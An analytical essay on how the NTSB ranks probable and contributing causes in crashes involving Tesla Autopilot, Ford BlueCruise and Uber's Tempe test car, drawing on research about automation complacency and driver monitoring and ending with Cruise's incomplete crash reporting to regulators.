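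In the next sentence, the board wrote that Autopilot's design had contributed to Brown's overreliance by permitting him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system against Tesla's guidance. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In the board's wording, the design led to overreliance, which led to inattention, and only the inattention led directly to the crash. After another Tesla hit a crossing truck at Delray Beach in 2019, the NTSB wrote that the design had contributed to the crash itself.

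In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. According to the NTSB's later summary of its partial-automation cases, the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard, although an attentive driver would have had time to. The NTSB included inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation in the probable cause, as it had in all its earlier cases of this kind.

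The driver's lapse is thus a fixture of the opening sentence, but the position of the design varies.

| Crash | What the driver did | What the system did | What the board wrote about the design | Where that stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Did not react to a crossing truck | Did not warn or brake | Permitted long disengagement and use against guidance | Contributing to the driver's overreliance |
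| Mountain View, 2018 | Did not respond, probably because of a phone game | Steered into the gore area | System limitations | Probable cause, first clause |
| Mountain View, 2018 | As above | Did not keep him attentive | Ineffective monitoring of the driver | Contributing factor |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Did not respond, probably because of the navigation screen | Did not brake for a stationary car | Unable to detect and respond to the car | First contributing factor |
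| Philadelphia, 2024 | Did not respond while impaired, probably on the phone, and speeding | Held 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and did not brake | Speed control inadequately integrated with the automation | Last contributing factor |

The system's behaviour is part of the probable cause in Mountain View, where Autopilot steered a car out of its lane, but only a contributing factor in San Antonio, where BlueCruise failed to act. The San Antonio driver also failed to act, yet his failure is the probable cause. The physics of the crash can't explain why his failure ranks above the system's, because either the driver or the system could have slowed the car. The ranking makes sense only if it was the driver's job to catch what the system missed, which is how the SAE scale divides the work at Level 2. It therefore depends on a judgement about who was responsible for what, even though the board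 does not assign blame.

The board named ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash, but did not mention monitoring in either statement of cause in the BlueCruise report. It left monitoring out even though it found that Ford's system "does not effectively mitigate" distraction and would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. The board may have done so because it considered Ford's camera an improvement on monitoring only the driver's hands, but it does not give a reason.

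The board listed the failure to detect a stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in San Antonio but left it out of the Philadelphia statement. This is odd, because Philadelphia was the only one of the two crashes for which investigators had a record of what the sensors detected. Perhaps the board thought the Philadelphia driver's speed already accounted for the failure, since it found that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at the speed limit. If so, the two statements are consistent, but a reader would have to work that out from the findings.

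### How the board ranked the factors in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash involved alcohol, a phone, speeding and a carmaker's design, so it is a good example of how the board orders factors. The board lists alcohol first, and the evidence for it is the strongest. The driver refused a police blood draw, but the hospital had tested her serum, the liquid part of the blood, about three and a half hours after the crash and found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre.

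Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the staff divided this by 1.2, which gives 0.105. They then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at an assumed rate of 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour. The result is 0.14 to 0.19, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired.

The evidence about cannabis is much weaker. A laboratory found its active ingredient in the driver's blood, but the level could mean either recent use by an occasional user or much earlier use by a frequent one. Nobody had recorded when the sample was taken. The board wrote only that cannabis "may have" worsened her impairment.

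The opening sentence names both distraction and alcohol. The board attributed the distraction to "likely" phone use, because of the dark object in the driver-facing photograph, and in turn to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Of these findings, overreliance has the weakest support. Investigators could not interview the driver and said they had no information about how familiar she was with the system. They inferred overreliance from where she held the phone, which kept her from getting alerts, and from an alert for looking away that she received 26 seconds before the crash.

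Later in the report, however, the board says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, which it can't have known in her case. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have looked at her phone in any car. The evidence is better for the San Antonio driver, who had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown in talking to Ford that he understood the system.

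Speeding is the first contributing factor. Given the road's curve and slope, a driver could have seen the stationary Hyundai from at least 524 feet away, unless the car that swerved ahead of the Ford blocked the view. A car covers that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at the work zone's 45 mph limit. The lower speed would also have been closer to those at which testers had tried the Ford's warning and braking systems.

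In finding 6, the board lists impairment, disengagement and speeding as "potentially interacting factors" in the driver's failure to respond. In its statement, the board keeps impairment and distraction in the probable cause but moves speeding down to a contributing factor. It doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that alcohol and distraction explain why the driver didn't respond at all, while speeding reduced the time she had to respond.

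Ford comes last. Drivers could use BlueCruise without the cruise control that follows speed limits, or set that feature to as much as 20 mph above the limit. There was no record of whether the feature was on. The board inferred that it was off because the car was going 71 mph, more than 20 mph above the temporary limit of 45. That assumes the car's camera had read the temporary signs, as the board thought it should have. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, under which the feature would have allowed 71 mph.

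Even with the feature on and the limit read correctly, the loosest setting would have allowed 65 mph. At that speed the clear view lasts about 5.5 seconds, only half a second longer than at 71 mph. Ford's design therefore makes much difference to the crash only when compared with a stricter one, in which the feature is always on and the margin is small. The board made that comparison and asked Ford to require appropriate speed tolerances. But the benefit of a stricter design is less certain than that of a sober driver or a lower speed, which may be why the board listed Ford's design last.

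### More causes than places

Asking what would have happened without a factor is a good way to rule out irrelevant factors. It is much less useful for choosing among the rest, because so many of them were necessary for the crash. For example, none of the crashes with a truck or a stationary car would have happened if the road had been clear.

In Williston, the board named the truck driver first in the probable cause. In San Antonio, it listed the Honda's position as the last contributing factor. It could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but the driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard, and the board wrote that he "may have been" stopped because of the alcohol. In Philadelphia, the board mentioned the stationary cars only to say that the driver failed to respond to them. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to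 help.

All these vehicles were equally necessary to the crashes, so the counterfactual test can't rank them. The main difference seems to be whether the driver had done something wrong. Turning across another car's right of way is a plain violation, drunkenness is a possible explanation for the Honda, and helping a stranger isn't wrong. Most people would find this ranking reasonable, but it comes from traffic rules and a sense of what drivers owe each other.

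The test can also exclude too much. The Philadelphia driver might well have hit the Hyundai if she had been sober but still looking at her phone, and she might also have hit it if she had put the phone away but been just as drunk. If either factor alone would have been enough, the crash would have happened without the other, and a strict test would wrongly exclude both. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor avoids this problem by requiring only that the accident would have been less likely without the factor, and the NTSB avoids it by treating the two as a combination. But likelihood is a matter of degree, so someone must decide how much of a difference a factor must make to be included in the opening sentence.

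The statement of probable cause also depends on the standard the board applies to each party. In the BlueCruise report, the board compared the drivers with attentive people and the braking systems with what tests had led it to expect. The drivers fell short of their standard, while the failure of the braking systems was "not unexpected". Yet the board also cites decades of research showing that people are poor at supervising automation, so the drivers' lapses were predictable too. If it had compared the drivers with ordinary drivers and the car with one that brakes for stationary vehicles, it could plausibly have put the design first on the same facts.

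The best defence of ranking causes is that a board that exists to prevent accidents has to get somebody to act, and a list of twenty equally ranked conditions gives nobody in particular a reason to. On this view, the main cause should be whatever people can most usefully change, and the board's judgement about that is worth more than a neutral inventory. The Mountain View statement supports this argument. It cites Autopilot's limitations, its monitoring of drivers, a police force that failed to report damage and a maintenance division that was slow to repair it, and in each case an organisation could do better.

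But the ranking of causes does not closely match how easily each can be changed. The drivers' lapses are in the probable cause of every crash here, and they are among the hardest things to change. The board writes that warnings to drivers have limited effect and that designs which keep people engaged are a "stronger approach". None of its six new recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes went to drivers. Three went to NHTSA, one to the Department of Transportation and two to Ford, which the Philadelphia statement names last.

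The board can also recommend action on a hazard without first ranking it as a cause of the crash under investigation. It sent its recommendation about the slow repair of crash attenuators to California's transportation agency in August 2019, six months before it voted on the cause of the Mountain View crash. In the BlueCruise report, it criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while the automation was on and asked Ford to change this, although neither driver had switched it off.

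Naming a factor in the statement does not ensure a response either. After the board named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash, it asked Tesla and other carmakers for stronger safeguards. Two years later, Fortune (2019) reported that the board had classified the other companies' responses as acceptable and that Tesla had never replied.

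## Why an inattentive driver can count as a design failure

The NTSB wanted the safeguards it requested from Tesla and other carmakers in 2017 to keep drivers watching the road. A driver who looks away while the car steers has already broken the rules for using it, so it may seem odd to ask the manufacturer to do something about that. The case for asking has four steps:

1. People are poor at supervising automation that nearly always works.
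2. Designers know this, because researchers have been reporting it for decades.
3. A system that permits long inattention therefore makes it likely that some drivers will stop watching.
4. When one of them crashes, the inattention is partly a product of the design.

Most of this depends on the claim about people, which researchers can test.

### Why supervising a car is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of the problem, though it was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, she argued, and then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Better automation gives the person less to respond to,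 so it can make the remaining job harder.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied a related problem, complacency, in laboratory experiments that the NTSB cites. Volunteers did simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they did well when monitoring was their only task.

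Having little to do except watch may itself make a driver inattentive, even though that last result seems to count against the driver. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes one hypothesis, that vigilance declines because an undemanding task leaves people under-aroused. A bored driver may then pick up a phone, which creates the divided attention that made the volunteers miss faults.

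Studies of people in real cars find more distraction with automation on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video of their highway driving to compare manual driving with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The 20 people who drove before the second update were more likely to be distracted with Pilot Assist on in the last two weeks than in the first two. The nine who drove after it spent more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on doing things like eating, grooming or using a phone, throughout the month.

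The study can't show why those nine drivers were so distracted. They had the newer software, but the researchers had also recruited them because they often drove on highways, and had emphasised the system's benefits in their training, while the others heard more about its limits. All 29 drivers chose when to switch the automation on, and may have chosen easy stretches where they would have been distracted anyway. That would not readily explain why 20 of them became more distracted as the month went on.

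*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, some of which employees drove to work or for leisure. Drivers' glances inside the car were shorter at higher speeds and longer when the car kept itself in its lane. So drivers seem to adjust to risk, and to worry less when steering is automated.

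Whether automation makes people worse at noticing hazards is less clear. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on an urban road where pedestrians and oncoming cars might cross their path. When driving manually, most participants responded before a potential hazard became a real one, but with hands-off automation they were more likely to respond only once it had. They knew that the system could not detect hazards, so misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier simulator studies found no major difference in hazard perception between manual driving and partial automation. In one 40-minute study, the overall results were similar, but performance declined more steeply with automation on.

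### What the steering wheel and the camera miss

A car can't measure attention directly, so carmakers measure something that usually goes with it. The older method uses a torque sensor, which registers the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first reminder comes after 15 seconds.

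The torque sensor can't monitor the driver's eyes, and it can miss a hand that is resting still. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS describes a second study with MIT, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by torque. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel in about half of them.

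Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Around the warnings, they also spent more of their time looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded correctly that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but the behaviour drivers learned here was nudging the wheel. The study had only 14 drivers, so the exact percentages may not hold for Tesla owners in general. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked someone out.

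A camera should do better because it tracks the driver's head and eyes. On the Fords in the 2024 crashes, it sat on top of the steering column, and the system counted drivers as attentive only when they looked towards the windshield. If the driver looked elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car gave a visual alert, with a chime unless the driver was looking at the instrument display. If the driver still did not look up, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a 0.2-second look at the windshield usually restarted the five-second clock.

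In the five seconds before he hit the Honda, the San Antonio driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the alert timer, so he got no alert. None of his looks at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car displays. The system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence, although its one photograph shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open.

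The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. The camera pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture an object between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. It therefore registered looking at a phone held there as looking at the road, although it correctly registered a gaze just below the windshield as off the road.

The NTSB compared Ford's system with the requirements of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

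| | Ford's camera system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

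The comparison shows that a stricter system is feasible, though it is a little unfair to Ford because the board used a protocol from October 2025 and the cars were 2022 models. A system that met the European requirement would have detected the San Antonio driver's repeated glances away from the road as distraction, unless he had looked back at the road for two full seconds between glances.

Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature checks for drowsiness by measuring variation in the driver's steering, so it does not work when BlueCruise is steering.

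### Restricting where the system works

A second safeguard is to prevent drivers from using the automation outside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for. Ford uses maps to restrict hands-free BlueCruise to certain highways with entrance and exit ramps, and above 80 mph the system switches to the version that requires hands on the wheel. After the Williston crash, the board asked six carmakers to build in such restrictions, because Tesla had left drivers to choose suitable roads.

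This restriction works without measuring the driver's attention, and the NTSB called Ford's version beneficial. Yet both Ford crashes happened on approved roads, because limiting the type of road did not remove the danger of approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow above 65 mph for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. It feared that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. That fear was reasonable, but the design left BlueCruise available at speeds where Ford was relying on the driver to deal with a stopped car, or on emergency braking that it did not expect to work.

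The hands-on version had far looser restrictions, and drivers could use it on most roads with lane markings at up to 113 mph. Neither version adapted to a work zone unless lanes closed or narrowed too much, so the reduced speed limit in Philadelphia did not by itself change how BlueCruise operated.

Designers can also keep drivers physically involved by letting them steer a little without switching the system off. Some systems instead deactivate as soon as the driver steers. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), IIHS found that people used to systems that deactivate are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Ford's system allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it before the crashes.

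### How the safeguards rate

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards on 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes how engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In January 2026, IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* still listed only those 14 systems.

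| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Use with safety features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

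Ford's monitoring was among the best in the group, though the engineers found that it did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. Ford's overall rating was poor partly because of other weaknesses, such as letting people use BlueCruise with emergency braking off. The good rating for reminders may not show how well they work for someone like the San Antonio driver, who kept glancing back, because the driver in the test IIHS describes looked away and stayed disengaged. The ratings apply to particular models and software, and Tesla has changed its system since the tests, which used versions that predate a December 2023 recall.

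### The case for holding the driver responsible

Carmakers have a strong reply. Ford told drivers in the owner's manual that they were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The San Antonio driver understood the system, chose to use it and got two alerts shortly before the crash. He only had to see the Honda and change lanes, as the woman ahead of him had done without cruise control.

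The reply also rests on the principle that predictable carelessness alone doesn't shift responsibility from the driver to the maker. People don't blame the maker of an ordinary car when a driver uses a phone at the wheel, although the maker could have predicted it. If predictability were enough, drivers would hardly be responsible for anything, and they might take less care.

The comparison with an ordinary car is weaker than it looks, though. A car without automated steering starts to drift within seconds when its driver looks away, which gives the driver a reason to look back. Partial automation almost always prevents the drift, so people learn from hundreds of uneventful trips that looking away is fine. As the NTSB points out, familiarity with a system can lead drivers to disengage, so knowing the rules is a weak defence against inattention.

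The warnings were also incomplete. Ford's manual contained general cautions about cruise control and poor visibility, but it did not specifically state that cruise control would ignore a stationary vehicle when the car was traveling above 65 mph. A driver could read the whole manual and still expect the car to brake. In an IIHS survey that the board cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Driver carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

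### Is assisted driving safer overall?

Manufacturers also argue that assisted driving prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla, for example, has long published the distance its cars travel per crash with the system on, alongside a national average. The idea is plausible because cruise control that keeps a safe distance reduces tailgating, and *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* suggests that automation could reduce the strain of driving in congestion or poor visibility.

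Comparing crashes per mile with and without partial automation can easily mislead. Drivers mostly use it on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Cars that have it tend to be newer and have other safety equipment, and their owners may differ from the average driver. A driver may also take over just before a crash, so the result depends on how long after a takeover the company still counts the system as on.

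IIHS (2024) tried to avoid some of these problems by comparing vehicles of the same model with different equipment. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding cruise control and partial automation brought no further benefit. The result for partial automation was similar in BMWs, although those with adaptive cruise control had fewer such claims than those with only warning and braking.

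Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police-reported crashes in 17 states. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with warning and emergency braking, and 62% lower for those that also had partial automation. The automation may not account for all of the additional reduction, which was just as large on slower roads, where people have little reason to use partial automation. The reduction was also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which may explain part of the difference.

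Neither study could establish whether the automation was on at the time of any crash. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. In June 2026, however, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 that the institute's data still showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring (*The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work—And Which Don't*). The evidence doesn't support the manufacturers' claim, but it also doesn't show that partial automation increases crashes.

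Even if BlueCruise were proven to improve safety, its design could still be at fault in a particular crash. A car with BlueCruise could be safer than one without it but more dangerous than the same car with a camera system that adds up short glances. The second comparison is the one that matters to a designer deciding how strict to make the monitoring.

### Where misuse stops excusing the driver

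Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions in a way the designer could have expected. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring that would account for such misuse. SAE never responded, and in 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

A driver can still be at fault for misuse that a designer could have foreseen. Euro NCAP requires cars to detect a phone at the top of the steering wheel, so Ford should have anticipated that drivers might hold one there to avoid alerts. If the Philadelphia driver did this, as the board inferred, she knew that she was supposed to be watching the road.

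The design excuses a lapse much more when a person would have it even while trying to follow the rules. Mind-wandering is the clearest example, since nobody decides to do it and a warning in a manual can't prevent it. The San Antonio driver's glances at the navigation screen are somewhere between that kind of lapse and a deliberate one. Looking at directions is a normal part of driving, and the car treated each glance as harmless, but he had just received two alerts and could have looked up for longer.

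Drunk driving is a hard case because it is easy to foresee, but the argument from vigilance doesn't apply to it. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 30% to 32% of American traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023, so anyone who sells a system that depends on a human supervisor can be certain that some supervisors will be drunk. But automation doesn't make people drunk in the way that it makes them inattentive, and a better attention alert would not have made the Philadelphia driver sober. None of the studies above tested whether partial automation makes people more willing to drive after drinking. If it does, the design would bear some responsibility for that too.

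The board's recommendation fits this distinction because it calls for alcohol detection in all new vehicles, with or without automation, and so treats drunk driving as a problem of cars in general. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. Better detection might have kept the Philadelphia driver off the road, but its absence doesn't excuse her decision to drive. Ford can still be criticised for letting BlueCruise run so far over the speed limit in a work zone, which would have been dangerous even with a sober driver.

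## Crashes with a paid test operator or no driver at all

The drivers in the Ford and Tesla crashes were customers. A carmaker can warn its customers and design the car to keep them alert, but it can't train, supervise or dismiss them. A company that tests or runs automated cars itself can do all of this with its paid operators, or it can run the cars without a driver. More of the explanation for a crash then lies inside the company, as the NTSB found after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

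### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

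| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
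| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle already in one. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Uber had also not included crossing a street away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians.

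At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of about 0.7 g. In such an emergency, Uber had designed the system to hold off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to act. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

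Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The worry was understandable, since another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The board accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, but only if other safeguards compensated for it.

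One such safeguard was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

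### The operator and her supervisors

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing her showed that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no activity.

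Investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it looks in the dashboard video. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator's inattention is harder to excuse than the San Antonio driver's glances at his navigation screen, because watching the road was her job and she had completed at least three weeks of training.

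Uber could have discovered what she was doing, because its cars recorded their operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore knew that some operators used their phones, but we can't tell from these checks how common this was, since most of them followed a report. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

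About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each test car. That person had monitored the software and noted events on a laptop, and Uber thought the new tablet made this simple enough for the operator to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also gave the operator a reason to look away from the road and removed a colleague who would almost certainly have noticed the operator watching a television show.

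### Safety culture as a cause

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It then lists three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. The board attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

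The board defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. No instrument records these, so investigators inferred them from what Uber lacked. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in that field. The division applied its drug-testing policy sporadically and never tested this operator, even after the crash. The board found no sign that drugs had affected her, so this lapse is evidence about the company's safety culture but played no part in the crash.

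Culture is therefore hard to test as a cause. Nobody can simulate the crash with better attitudes at Uber, as Volvo could with its automatic braking switched on, and almost any company will look careless to someone who reads its files after a death. But in this case, culture explains how the separate failures combined. Uber switched off Volvo's braking, restricted its own and removed the second employee. Each decision was defensible if the other safeguards were strong, but together they left nearly everything to one person, and it was nobody's main job at Uber to notice that.

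Uber's handling of jaywalking suggests the same problem. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this, but had not designed its software to account for it.

The last two contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. She had crossed illegally, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median beside the crash site had decorative brickwork that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The board describes the bricks but leaves them out of its findings. Arizona required no safety application from companies that tested with a person on board.

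### The moral crumple zone

The operator may simply have been the most convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this possibility after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

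Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Her second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring the plane suddenly had to fly it. They failed to recover from a stall. The official report also discussed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and their training, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

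Elish does not think this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief soon told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charging the operator. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company.

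The Tempe crash provides stronger support for Elish's account of who gets blamed than for her account of limited control. The operators at Three Mile Island had false information, whereas the Uber operator had a clear view, working brakes and probably enough time. Her job didn't make her watch television. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and its system's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use.

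Eleven of the NTSB's 19 findings concern Uber's system, its management or the changes it made after the crash, and two concern the operator's inattention. None of the six recommendations went to operators. In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the managers had become complacent too, because they dropped the second employee when testing was going well.

Yet the board named the operator first, and many readers will remember only that. The evidence did not require this order. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but according to the simulations, so would Volvo's automatic braking. In the Ford crashes, the board ranked the driver first because supervising the car was the driver's job. In Tempe, Uber had created the job, chosen the operator and neglected to check on her, so the board could reasonably have put the company first.

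### What Cruise told its regulators

Investigators of the Tempe crash could check some of what Uber gave them. Volvo's recorders held much of the same data on the car's movements, and the two sets matched. The investigators also interviewed the operator, although she was wrong about the tablet. When a car crashes with nobody in it, officials can be much more dependent on the company for evidence.

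On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after that kind of collision. The car therefore moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

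Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day and played them video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the video it saw had ended at the first stop, before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024.

The lawyers found that Cruise staff had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

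California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's utilities commission later fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's required crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

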